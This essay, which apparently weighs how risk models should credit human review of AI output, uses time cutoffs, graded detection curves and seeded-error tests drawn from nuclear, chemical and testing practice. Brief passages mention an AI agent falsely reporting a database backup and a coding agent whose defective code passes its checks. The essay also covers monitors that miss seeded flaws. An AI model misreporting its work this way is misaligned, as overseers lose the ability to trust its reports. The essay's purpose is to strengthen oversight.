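The missing entry matters for review because it sits just above the cutoff. A reviewer who has barely had time to understand an item is unlikely to catch 90% of its errors. A rule that jumps from no credit to 0.9 therefore gives too much credit to reviews just above the cutoff.

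An analyst also can't assume that SPAR-H's levels err on the side of caution. Whaley and colleagues describe the time levels for diagnosis as best estimates that are "not deliberately conservative". They also warn against overly precise time estimates that create threshold effects. For instance, they advise analysts to assign the nominal level when a crew has between 25 and 30 minutes for diagnosis, even when that is twice the nominal time.

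SPAR-H's error probabilities transfer badly to human review. A nominal value of 0.01 would mean that a reviewer with enough time catches 99% of errors, whereas See and colleagues put typical error rates in inspection at 20% to 30%. SPAR-H also leaves out the time spent, so a reviewer who has an hour but approves after four seconds could qualify for the expansive level, with a one in 10,000 chance of missing the error. A cutoff for review needs the same structure, but its inputs should be the logged time on the item and detection rates from people doing that kind of review.

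### How long an operator needs before an alarm counts

Chemical plants use a blunter rule in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). An analyst estimates how often something will go wrong and multiplies that by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. An operator's response to an alarm can count as a safeguard, but *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) requires that the operator be able to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it before a deadline, the *maximum allowable response time*. Bridges and Clark expect the response to fail about 5% of the time if every human factor is at its best, and analysts would normally round that up to 10%. At 10%, an overflow that would otherwise happen once in ten years counts as once in a hundred.

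*Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026) describes LOPA's rules as deliberately rigid, to simplify and standardise what counts as a safeguard. Analysts who follow them should get the risk right to within an order of magnitude, using simple arithmetic. A company that reviews AI output could likewise accept a rough figure because different analysts would all calculate it in the same way.

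Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, say the allowable response time should be more than ten minutes if the operator has to troubleshoot out in the plant, and more than five if they can do everything from the control room. It should also usually be no more than half the process safety time, which is the time available before the accident. For example, if a tank would overflow 30 minutes after the level starts to go wrong, the operator should have to finish responding within 15.

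They use a separate test to decide whether an analyst can assume the 10% failure rate on expert judgement alone. The analyst cannot do so if any of these is true:

- the operator has less than 15 minutes to detect, diagnose and act
- the operator has no explicit criteria and instructions for the response
- a critical or emergency response involves several people
- the response gives no feedback that it is working.

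In any of these cases, the analyst must calculate a failure rate from the conditions of the task or collect data at the site.

The item about feedback is hard for AI review to meet. An operator who closes the right valve sees the tank level stop rising, but a reviewer who approves a faulty summary usually sees no effect. By this test, many reviews would receive the standard credit only with evidence that reviewers detect errors, however much time the reviewers had.

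In chemical plants, too, operators can have enough time to respond without their response counting as a valid safeguard. Bridges and colleagues reproduce part of a hazard study of storage spheres in which operators had more than 60 minutes after a low-level alarm to switch to another tank. The study listed their response only as a possible safeguard. To make it valid, the study recommended describing the response in a troubleshooting guide and having each operator practise it once a year.

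A cutoff is easy to state, but practice varies on how many minutes to require, and even more on how much credit to give. Petro Solutions' trade article *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* gives 10 to 15 minutes as the typical minimum for a control-room response, two or three times the figure from Bridges and colleagues. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit in LOPA, while others let them reduce the estimated risk by a factor of up to 100. Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, distinguishes alarms that reduce risk by a factor of up to ten from those that reduce it by more, and sets out the standard it expects for each. But its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets no minimum number of minutes and does not cover the operator's reliability.

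These minimums also apply to the time an operator has available, not the time they spend. Fixing a problem in 30 seconds is good, but finishing a review in 30 seconds may be a bad sign, so the ten-minute minimum can't be used to decide how long someone should spend on a summary.

The order of the decisions does carry over. The analyst first checks whether the response meets the minimum conditions, and only then decides how much credit it deserves. The French industrial risk institute INERIS explicitly separates these steps in its Omega 20 method, where human safety barriers must meet minimum criteria before their performance is evaluated as a "confidence level". For AI review, a minimum time could be one of the criteria, alongside adequate training and access to the source documents.

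### How test designers find the line

When a test has no consequences for the people taking it, some of them click through questions faster than anyone could read them. Researchers in educational testing call this rapid guessing. They set a time threshold for each question to separate rapid guesses from real attempts, and there are four common ways to set it.

The simplest cutoff is a fixed number of seconds. *Response Time Effort* (Wise and Kong, 2005) used three seconds for short questions, five for medium ones and ten for long ones. Another option is a share of the average time examinees take on the question. *Setting Response Time Thresholds for a CAT Item Pool* (Wise and Ma, 2012) proposed 10% of that average, up to a maximum of ten seconds.

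Researchers can also plot how long everyone took. The plot often has two humps, an early one from people who guessed and a later one from people who tried. Researchers set the threshold in the gap between them. Finally, they can look for the time at which accuracy rises above chance, as Guo and colleagues (2016) did in *A New Procedure for Detection of Students' Rapid Guessing Responses Using Response Time*.

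Some researchers score tests with what amounts to a sharp cutoff at a response-time threshold. *An Application of Item Response Time* (Wise and DeMars, 2006) proposes a model in which an answer faster than the threshold has the same chance of being right whoever gave it. For slower answers, the chance depends on the person's ability in the usual way.

When applied to review, none of the first three methods measures whether anyone is catching errors. A cutoff set as a share of the average time also becomes more lenient when the whole team rushes. If reviewers average 90 seconds on an item, a 10% cutoff is nine seconds, but if they all speed up to 30 seconds, it falls to three. A gap between two humps in the review times shows that there are two ways of working, but the slower group might still be missing most of the errors.

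The accuracy method transfers best. On a question with four options, a person who guesses is right 25% of the time. The researcher sorts the answers from fastest to slowest and, for each response time, calculates the share of correct answers among those that took that long or less. The threshold is the response time at which that share rises above 25% and stays above it.

The success rate from guessing varies between reviewers, because some people reject far more items than others. The organisation therefore has to mix seeded errors with clean items, record the time and verdict for each, and track D, which measures detection adjusted for guessing, instead of the share of correct answers.

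Here is an invented example with 100 faulty and 100 correct items in each time band.

| Time spent | Faulty items rejected | Correct items rejected | D within the band | D for all reviews so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to 15 seconds | 19 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 15 to 20 seconds | 28 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 20 to 30 seconds | 46 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

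Reviewers who take less than ten seconds reject faulty and correct items equally often, which is no better than guessing. Between 10 and 15 seconds, they reject 19 faulty items and 10 correct ones, a difference that is not significant at the usual 5% level. Between 15 and 20 seconds, they reject 28 faulty items and 10 correct ones, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. A tester who wants clear evidence would therefore not count reviews shorter than 15 seconds, although reviewers seem to start detecting faults at around ten.

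The running total in the last column rises more slowly because it still includes all the reviews that were too short. In a smaller test, relying on it could easily lead to a cutoff later than 15 seconds. A late cutoff is the safer error for a risk model, but it also denies credit to reviewers who were catching something.

The result depends on whether reviewers chose their own pace. If they did, the quick rejections may mostly be of glaring errors, and the same few seconds would be useless for catching subtle ones. Heitz's warning about ordinary work logs applies here too, and the remedy is again to assign time limits at random.

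A 15-second cutoff would also be too early for a fixed credit of any size, because reviews of 15 to 20 seconds catch only about a fifth of the errors in this example. Test designers can accept a cutoff this early because they only want to remove answers that carry no information about the examinee. A risk model needs a cutoff at the sufficient time, which comes later, and can use the chance-level time to discard reviews that no rule should count.

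### Reviewers who settle at the line

The main objection to a cutoff is that people will work to it. With the line at 60 seconds and a credit of 0.64, a reviewer who stays for the sixtieth second lowers the reported number of escaped errors from 200 to 72 per 10,000 summaries. If they stay for another full minute, the true number falls by 40 but the reported number doesn't move. A manager with a backlog would see little reason to pay for that minute. (Doctors who perform colonoscopies have a similar line, a six-minute standard for withdrawing the instrument.)

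Rapid-guessing thresholds mostly avoid this problem because researchers usually apply them after the test. Examinees don't know the threshold, and those who guess just want to finish. Reviewers, however, will learn about a 60-second minimum within a day, especially if the software greys out a button until the time has passed. Some will then open an item, wait and click. Reviews of 61 seconds may fill the gap between the two humps in the distribution of review times, and the cutoff would then no longer separate careless work from careful work.

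The harm this does depends on how long reviewers spent on each summary before the rule. If they all spent two minutes and drop to 60 seconds when the rule comes in, escaped errors more than double, from 32 to 72 per 10,000.

Now suppose that half of the reviews last 30 seconds, the other half last two minutes, and about 80 errors escape. If every review takes 60 seconds instead, 72 escape, and the average review is 15 seconds shorter. Detection rises fastest at the start of a review, so the extra 30 seconds in the short reviews catch more errors than are missed by cutting a minute from the long ones. Clustering at the cutoff can therefore be an improvement, provided that reviewers spend the 60 seconds reviewing.

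The larger danger is an outdated credit. An organisation might measure detection among its two-minute reviewers, find 84%, and write a rule that assigns 0.84 to any review over 60 seconds. Once reviewers settle at 60 seconds, the model's estimate stays at 32 escaped errors while 72 get through. This can happen without deliberate gaming, since a growing workload would also push reviewers towards the 60-second minimum.

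The best reply is to set the credit at the detection rate measured at the cutoff. A review that stops at 60 seconds then gets 0.64, which matches its detection rate, and a longer review gets less credit than its detection rate would justify. Bunching can still make the reviews worse, but it can't make the model overestimate detection. Laumann and Rasmussen's extra level has much the same effect in SPAR-H, because it puts a low credit next to the point of certain failure. The drawback is that the model gives no reason to do a more careful review, so an organisation that needs 80% detection has to move the cutoff to 98 seconds.

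The cutoff should also depend on the item. A 400-word summary takes about 100 seconds to read, so a reviewer who stops at a 60-second cutoff has read at most 60% of it. A 100-word summary takes 25 seconds, and a reviewer who has finished checking it at 40 seconds would have to wait another 20. Reviewers learn from such waits that the timer has nothing to do with the work. Alarm response times vary at least as much. Bridges and Clark mention manual valves that take several operators more than an hour to close, for which a ten-minute minimum would be meaningless.

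Setting a separate cutoff for each kind of item requires an estimate of how long that kind takes to review. For reactor crews, Whaley and colleagues suggest estimating the time a better-than-average operator needs and adding a small but significant margin. For human review, the estimate should be based on trials and the amount of material. If it were based on the team's recent logs, the cutoff would fall as reviewers sped up.

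An organisation can also use more than one cutoff. On the illustrative curve, reviewers catch half of the errors in 42 seconds and 80% in 98 seconds. The rule could give no credit below 42 seconds, 0.5 from 42 to 98 seconds, and 0.8 after that. A reviewer who stops at either cutoff gets credit equal to the share of errors caught by then, and one who has already spent 42 seconds has a reason to continue. Each new cutoff requires another measurement. As the cutoffs get closer together, the jumps in credit get smaller, and with enough cutoffs the rule becomes a graded discount.

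## The case for a graded discount

On the illustrative curve, a 41-second review catches 49% of errors, a 43-second review catches 51% and a 400-second review catches 90%. A cutoff at 42 seconds gives the 41-second review no credit and gives the other two the same credit of 0.5, even though the 43-second review misses about five times as many errors as the 400-second one. The organisation has the review times in its logs, but the cutoff discards that information, which makes the risk estimate less accurate.

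Under a graded discount, the risk model credits each item's review with the detection probability that the detection curve gives for the time the reviewer spent. Time beyond a minimum then also lowers the risk estimate, so a manager can see what the extra time achieves.

Giving a review too little credit is the safer mistake for the total risk, as supporters of a cutoff can point out, but it can mislead whoever decides what to fix. El-Shanawany's *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis* gives an example from a gas-cooled reactor, where operators have to inject nitrogen to keep the reactor shut down if some control rods fail to drop. A cautious analysis assumes that they have three hours and a 0.001 probability of failing. El-Shanawany replaced the three hours with a spread of times from three to 24 hours and let the error probability fall as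 the time grew, which gave an average of 0.00065. Operator failure was the largest contributor to the risk under the cautious analysis, at about half of the total, but came second to a valve failing to open when the spread was used.

A plant that relied on the cautious figure might retrain its operators when a better valve would have done more good. El-Shanawany chose the curve for simplicity and says it has no basis in human reliability research, so the example can't show which repair should come first. It does show that caution in one part of a model can change the order of priorities.

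### Time-reliability curves

Nuclear analysts have used graded curves for decades. A *time-reliability curve* plots the chance that a crew has still not responded correctly against the time since an event began. THERP, the source of SPAR-H's time levels, has one for diagnosis. Guttmann and Swain's 1983 *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* includes a table for quick first estimates, which lists the chance of failure as 0.5 at 10 minutes after the alarm, 0.1 at 20 minutes, 0.01 at 30 minutes and 0.001 at an hour.

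Most of the gain from extra time comes early. Between 10 and 20 minutes, the chance of a correct diagnosis rises from 50% to 90%. The next 10 minutes add 9 percentage points, and the 30 minutes after that add less than 1. SPAR-H turned this curve into steps, so its levels are a coarse graded discount with a cutoff at one end.

THERP's figures rest partly on expert judgement and on data from other industries, such as chemical processing, according to Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*. Later curves came from simulators. In the 1980s, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) observed crews from six nuclear plants in 117 kinds of interaction and collected more than 1,000 data points. Its method, known as HCR/ORE, needs only the median response time and a measure of spread, σ. If response times are lognormal, then

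P(no response by time t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t / median) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an immediate response at a pressurised water reactor, the average σ was 0.57. Half the crews have then not responded by the median time, 11% have not responded by twice that time, and 3% by three times.

Boring and Gertman warn that this is the chance of no response, which is less than the full chance of error. A crew can respond in time and still do the wrong thing. The distinction matters even more for review, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" has responded. To use such a curve, an analyst would need data on when reviewers find errors rather than when they close items.

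The rival curves have a similar shape but different timing. Laumann and Rasmussen cite a comparison of THERP's curve with curves from Électricité de France and the HCR family. The curves differ in how long the error probability stays at its starting value of 0.5 and, to some extent, in when it has fallen to 0.1. Experts therefore disagree on the time scale even for the control rooms the curves were meant for. An organisation can reasonably borrow the idea that detection rises smoothly, but it has to measure how fast detection rises for its own reviewers.

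### When the time required exceeds the time available

The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method also produces a graded curve. Pt, the chance of running out of time, falls gradually as the time available grows, and the method combines it with Pc, the chance of a mistake when time is sufficient.

Suppose the time a task takes is normally distributed, with a mean of 45 seconds and a standard deviation of 15. The probability of running out of time, Pt, is 0.16 if 60 seconds are available and 0.84 if only 30 are. If Pc, the probability of error when there is enough time, is 0.10, the total error probability is 0.24 at 60 seconds and 0.86 at 30. It rises gradually as the available time falls, with no sharp cutoff.

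In *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions*, NRC staff members Franklin, Grasso and Levine (2022) applied the method to a worker at a nuclear fuel plant who sees a white cloud of escaping uranium hexafluoride. The worker has to recognise the danger, stop work and reach safety within 60 seconds of the release. The door is three metres away in a small room and 30 metres away, across a slippery floor, in a large one. Outdoors, the worker also has to lift a 20-pound pin to open the gate.

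| Place | Time required, fastest to slowest | Mean | Pt | Pc | Total error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small room | 10 to 52 s | 31 s | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Large room | 18 to 82 s | 50 s | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Outdoors | 20 to 92 s | 56 s | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average worker gets out in time in all three places. A rule that only compared the average with the limit would pass all of them, although the chance of running out of time varies from 0.3% to 41%. This is good evidence for using the whole distribution, at least if the times are right. The analysts estimated them without timing any workers.

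Most of Pc has little to do with speed. The largest part is a 14% chance that the worker decides to finish a routine job before leaving, because the plant might otherwise be unsafe. More time would not remove that conflict, just as it would not give a reviewer knowledge they lack.

### Putting time spent into the formula

To use the method for review, an analyst has to replace the time available with the time spent. If a reviewer has an hour for the 45-second task above but approves after four seconds, this substitution raises Pt from practically zero to about 0.997.

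The detection probability then follows from the same formula:

D(t) = (1 − Pc) × P(time required ≤ t)

The illustrative curve already has this form. Its ceiling of 0.9 corresponds to a Pc of 0.1. The time required is ten seconds of reading plus an exponentially distributed search time with a mean of 40 seconds. Search theory and human reliability analysis therefore lead to the same kind of curve, and the analyst only has to choose a distribution for the time required.

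The meaning of "time required" also has to change, from the time a reviewer needs to finish the check to the time they would need to find the error. A worker who is only halfway to the door at the end of the minute has failed, but a reviewer who stops halfway through a summary may already have found the wrong figure. If the full check takes 45 seconds, a systematic reader has covered two thirds of the text by 30 seconds, and a formula based on finished checks would give no credit for that. Completion times are easier to collect, and they give a cautious estimate, since a reviewer who would find the error at all finds it by the end of the check.

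Another difference is that the minute at the fuel plant is fixed before the worker starts to run, whereas reviewers decide when to stop and may spend longer on hard items. The analyst therefore needs a curve from trials with imposed time limits, for the reason Heitz gives about work logs.

Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that using a single figure for the time required can hide the risk that comes from variation between crews. They build distributions from the times crews took in simulated accidents. Averaging the time spent hides risk in a similar way, so the analyst should apply the curve to each item and then add up the results.

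### The two rules on the same thousand items

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 summaries, of which 20 contain an error. It spends 30 seconds each on half of them and 120 seconds each on the other half, with ten errors in each half. According to the curve, the short reviews miss 6.5 errors and the long ones miss 1.6, for a total of about eight. Under a 42-second cutoff with a credit of 0.5, the risk model counts all ten errors in the short reviews and five in the long ones as missed, for a total of 15.

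If the curve is right, the cutoff nearly doubles the estimated risk. It also overstates the benefit of improving the AI system. Halving the system's error rate would prevent four escapes, but a model with the cutoff would predict 7.5. The organisation might then pay for a better AI system when longer reviews would have been cheaper.

The curve might be wrong, however. Suppose the summaries are harder to search than those in the trial, and τ is 80 seconds instead of 40. About 11 errors would then escape, which is more than the curve's estimate of eight but still within the cutoff's estimate of 15.

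The cutoff was safe because of how the team spent its time. The next table shows this by comparing three ways of working, each with 20 errors in 1,000 items.

| Time spent per item | Curve's estimate (correct if τ is 40 s) | Cutoff's estimate | True escapes if τ is 80 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 30 s, half 120 s | 8.0 | 15 | 11.3 |
| All 75 s | 5.5 | 10 | 10.0 |
| All 42 s, at the cutoff | 10 | 10 | 14 |

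With mixed review times, the cutoff has a large margin because it gives no credit for what short reviews catch and too little for long ones. At 75 seconds, that margin has just run out. When everyone stops at the cutoff, both rules give a figure of ten escapes, but 14 occur. They are equally wrong because the credit of 0.5 was read from the same mistaken curve.

A minimum review time protects against a badly chosen discount curve mainly while reviewers spend longer than the minimum, and a growing workload pushes them towards it. An organisation could restore the safety margin by lowering the fixed credit for reviews that meet the minimum, but it could lower the curve just as easily.

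### Sparse data for short reviews

The best objection to a graded discount is that the credit it gives very short reviews depends on whichever formula the analyst fitted to longer ones. Organisations have little reason to run trials of five- or ten-second reviews, and reviewers find so little in that time that a small trial would mostly measure noise.

Suppose an organisation tests its reviewers at 30, 60 and 120 seconds. The illustrative curve predicts that they catch 35%, 64% and 84% of errors. A simple exponential curve with no delay, no ceiling and a τ of 60 seconds predicts 39%, 63% and 86%. The organisation would need many hundreds of seeded errors at each time to tell the two curves apart. But at ten seconds, the illustrative curve gives no credit and the simple one gives 0.15. If reviewers approved 10,000 summaries after ten seconds each, a model using the simple curve would count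 31 errors as caught when the reviewers had caught none.

The choice of formula matters a great deal for careless reviews, which a time rule is supposed to expose, but very little for careful ones. A cutoff avoids this problem if it lies within the range the organisation tested.

The simulator data has a similar limit at the other end, when time is not the constraint. Boring and Gertman describe HCR/ORE as overly optimistic there because the curve keeps falling towards zero error. EPRI developed a second method, based on decision trees, partly to put a lower limit on the HCR/ORE error estimates. The trees cover causes of failure that more time may not fix, such as misleading information or a misread instruction. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) similarly discusses minimum values for the chance that several human failures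 occur together. For review, a lower limit on error means an upper limit on detection, and the curve needs one even if no reviewer in the trial reached it.

### False precision

A curve can produce a credit of 0.354 for a 30-second review, and a reader may take the third digit seriously. The see-and-flee analysis shows how imprecise such figures can be. Its three analysts first estimated the times separately, and Franklin and colleagues report individual Pt values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.50 for the large room. The NRC had developed IDHEAS-ECA partly to reduce such disagreement between analysts.

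The combined figure of 0.27 also depends on how the team merged its estimates. It treated the lowest and highest times as roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles and divided the range by four to get the standard deviation. In a normal distribution those percentiles are about 3.3 standard deviations apart, so the team should have divided by 3.3, which would raise Pt to 0.30. The team also added the slowest estimates for noticing, understanding, deciding and running to get the slowest overall time, and did the same with the fastest. Adding them this way is reasonable if a worker who is slow at one stage is slow at all of them. If the stages vary independently, the spread is much narrower and Pt falls to about 0.15.

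Estimates remain uncertain even when they are based on measured data. EPRI's average σ of 0.57 had lower and upper bounds of 0.26 and 0.88. If the time available is twice the median response time, the chance of no response is 0.4% at the lower bound and 22% at the upper. The NRC acknowledges that many conventional methods lack a strong data basis and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of its decisions.

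A cutoff still has the advantage that an organisation needs to test only one review length. This matters when the budget is small, since 150 seeded errors could test one length thoroughly or three roughly. But giving a 30-second review zero credit doesn't remove the uncertainty about how much credit it deserves. The rule assigns the lowest possible value, and the organisation has no estimate of how far that is from the truth.

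A sensible decision takes the whole range of possible values for τ into account. If τ might be anything from 40 to 80 seconds, the mixed team lets through between 8 and 11 errors. An organisation that can tolerate 12 errors does not need a more precise estimate of τ, but one that can tolerate only 10 has to test further or lengthen the reviews.

### Counting time pressure twice

An analyst can count a shortage of time twice in a risk model, by raising the error probability because there is little time and raising it again because people under time pressure feel stressed. SPAR-H makes this easy to do because its main definition puts time pressure under stress, while one of its guidelines also mentions perceived time pressure under available time. Laumann and Rasmussen cite an analysis by Boring in which analysts' ratings of the two factors correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action.

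One suggested explanation for the correlation between the available time and stress ratings is that their definitions overlap. The correlation alone can't prove that analysts counted the same thing twice, since emergencies with little time probably are more stressful. But the two ratings are clearly not independent, and multiplying them as if they were will overstate the effect of time. Laumann and Rasmussen would count time pressure under available time and reserve the stress factor for fear of harm.

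IDHEAS-ECA separates the two more clearly. Pt is the chance of not finishing in time, and Pc includes mistakes people make because they feel hurried, even when they have enough time. In the see-and-flee analysis, urgency adds 10% to the base chance of a wrong decision and triples the base chance of a slip in carrying it out. Any double counting there has little effect, since removing the urgency factor lowers the total error probability for the large room only from 0.39 to 0.38.

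For review, the risk of double counting depends on how the organisation measured its detection curve. If reviewers in the trial knew they had 30 seconds, the 30-second result already includes whatever they missed by hurrying, so the analyst should not add a separate penalty for time pressure. If the testers let people work calmly and stopped them without warning, the result includes what they missed in the text they hadn't read, but not what they would have missed by hurrying, and a penalty may be justified. A penalty may also be justified when the analyst applies a curve measured in a quiet room to a team with a long queue.

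A curve measured on harder items already includes the effect of their complexity, so an analyst who uses that curve should not also raise the base error rate for complexity.

Counting a factor twice usually makes the model too cautious, and some risk owners would accept that. But it also exaggerates the benefit of giving reviewers more time, so an organisation could hire more reviewers to reduce a risk that its model overstates.

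### A curve that starts late and stays low

Two changes to the graded discount would address much of this. The risk model would take the credit from a lower confidence bound on the curve instead of the best estimate, and it would give no credit for reviews no longer than the chance-level time, whatever the fitted formula predicts.

Suppose the organisation places 50 seeded errors in reviews of each of three lengths, with no false alarms to subtract. Reviewers catch 18 of them at 30 seconds, 32 at 60 seconds and 42 at 120. The lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.24, 0.50 and 0.71. A separate test of short reviews, like the one in the previous section, found no clear sign of detection before 15 seconds. The combined rule could then be:

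| Time spent | Credit |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 seconds | 0 |
| 15 to 30 seconds | Rises from 0 to 0.24 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | Rises from 0.24 to 0.50 |
| 60 to 120 seconds | Rises from 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Over 120 seconds | 0.71 |

The credit rises in a straight line within each band. This is cautious if detection rises ever more slowly after the delay, because a straight line between two points on such a curve lies below the curve. It also avoids having to choose between the exponential formula and its alternatives. The credit stops rising at the longest review time the organisation has tested.

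For the team that splits its time between 30 and 120 seconds, the combined rule gives an estimate of 10.5 escapes, compared with 8 under the illustrative curve and 15 under the cutoff. If everyone settles at 42 seconds, the combined rule gives 13 and the cutoff gives 10. The combined rule therefore gives a lower estimate than the cutoff for a team that does many long reviews, and a higher one for a team that keeps its reviews to the minimum time.

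The zero-credit band matters when some reviewers click through. Suppose a fifth of the 1,000 items get five seconds each, half of the rest get 30 seconds, and the other half get 120. On the illustrative curve, 10.4 errors escape. A model with the simple exponential curve would estimate 9.6, partly because it credits the five-second clicks with some detection. The combined rule gives those clicks no credit and estimates 12.4.

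The rule takes more work to set up than a cutoff because it requires tests at several review lengths. It also gives no credit to reviews of 10 to 15 seconds, which catch at most 11% of errors on the illustrative curve. Omitting this small benefit from a risk model is less harmful than crediting reviews in which nobody has read anything.

A confidence bound accounts only for chance variation in the trial, so it doesn't correct for a trial that used easier errors than the real work contains. If τ is really 80 seconds, the team with mixed times lets through 11.3 errors, compared with the combined rule's estimate of 10.5, and the team at 42 seconds lets through 14, compared with an estimate of 13. The rule comes much closer than the unadjusted curve but still slightly underestimates the errors in both cases. An organisation that expects harder material would have to lower the credit further or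 test its reviewers again on that material.

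## The case for crediting measured detection instead of time

The formula for escaped errors includes a detection probability, d, but not review time. A cutoff and a graded discount both estimate d from review time, and both need a trial with seeded errors to establish how the two are related. An organisation that has run such a trial already knows what share of errors its reviewers catch, so it could put that figure into the risk model and leave time out. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) offers executives much the same test, which is to seed known errors and measure how often reviewers catch them.

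Time is a poor measure of detection when reviewers differ in skill. Airport screeners decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. The trained screeners described earlier were more accurate and faster than the untrained ones, taking under six seconds on average to find an explosive device. A six-second minimum would probably have excluded many of the trained group's detections and kept most of the untrained group's.

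Where a reviewer looks also matters. With a single lookup, the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment checked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by choosing at random.

A slow reviewer may still lack the evidence that would reveal an error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an AI agent's mistakes by reviewing its output alone. If an agent wrongly reports that it has backed up a database, someone could study the report for an hour without learning whether the backup was made.

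### Physicians with a failing AI

An experiment by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues shows how badly review can go even when nobody is rushing (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They told the participants that the system was 96% accurate, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten.

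Half of the physicians saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone could replay a recording as often as they liked.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Even in the first block, a risk model should give their review negative credit, because the AI system alone would have scored 90%. The system gave only one wrong answer for the first ten sounds, but the physicians got 1.9 wrong on average, so they must have overturned some correct answers.

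In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy equals the share of errors they caught. Those who saw the recommendation first caught 65%, and those who judged first caught 52%. Random guessing would catch 50%. The reported spreads imply a p-value of about 0.09 for the gap between the two groups, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm and no evidence that it helps.

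The judge-first group's initial answers did not get significantly worse across the four blocks. From the second block on, they were more accurate than the physicians' final answers, so some physicians had the right answer and then changed it. In a time log, their reviews would have looked careful, with a first judgement and then a second look. Only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the system had got worse, and 18 did so when asked directly.

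The experiment shows that an unhurried review by qualified people can catch little more than half of the errors. It can't show that time makes no difference, because it did not vary the time. The blocks also always came in the same order, and in the last one the picture of each sound came from a different recording, which may have confused people.

### Programmers who ran the wrong checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people oversee a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

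The participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 usable tasks, or 39%. They failed in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had simply clicked through. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the mandatory check, but in 23 of these it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks they examined a risk that the requirements pointed to, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. (The other two fixes came from less targeted checking.)

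One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would never reveal the bug, no matter how long the participant spent on it. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the total should be zero.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

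The same study also contains good evidence for crediting time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but were about equally confident in both cases. Part of the gap must come from fixing the defect after finding it. Even so, time was a much better guide than confidence to whether they had caught the defect, so a case for measured detection has to leave some use for time.

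### How to run a seeded-error test

The tester starts with items that an expert has verified and changes one thing in each, as in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science. Because each item has a single known change, the tester knows what the reviewer should have found.

The changes should cover every kind of error the risk model counts, including missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. People may have different blind spots, but a test with only wrong figures can't measure whether they notice omissions.

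Next, the tester inserts the faulty items into the ordinary queue at random, in the same format as the rest. Reviewers can know that they are being tested, but not which items are tests. If a reviewer approves a faulty test item, someone has to intercept it before it reaches a patient or a claimant.

The tester then counts how many faulty items and how many correct items the reviewers reject, and calculates D, the detection measure adjusted for guessing. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system in that test could have scored well by flagging everything. Finally, the organisation repeats the test, particularly after it changes the AI system.

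*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, July 2026), a proposal on software security, also discusses seeded errors. It lists seven conditions for effective review and an indicator for each.

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of seeded faults the reviewer catches without AI help |
| Time | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
| Information | Missing fields in the decision records |
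| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded before the AI's answer appeared; rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded faults over time; override rate compared with the AI's error rate |
| Independence | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Power to halt | Time taken to halt the system in drills |

Some of these are weaker than others. Very short reviews can go unnoticed in a median review time, as they can in an average. Asking reviewers for their judgement before showing them the verdict made no improvement in the heart-sound experiment. The override rate is easy to collect and useful, since someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate isn't reviewing it.

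AI companies do not seem to have published such a test of their own reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes seeding flaws in the work of AI agents and measuring how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, but notes that nobody has yet run or publicly shared a comparable test of the reviewers. If the monitors pass 70% of the flaws on to reviewers, who catch 80% of those, the whole chain catches 56%. An analyst who credits the monitors separately should use 80% for the reviewers, because the 56% already accounts for the monitors.

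### Threat image projection at airports

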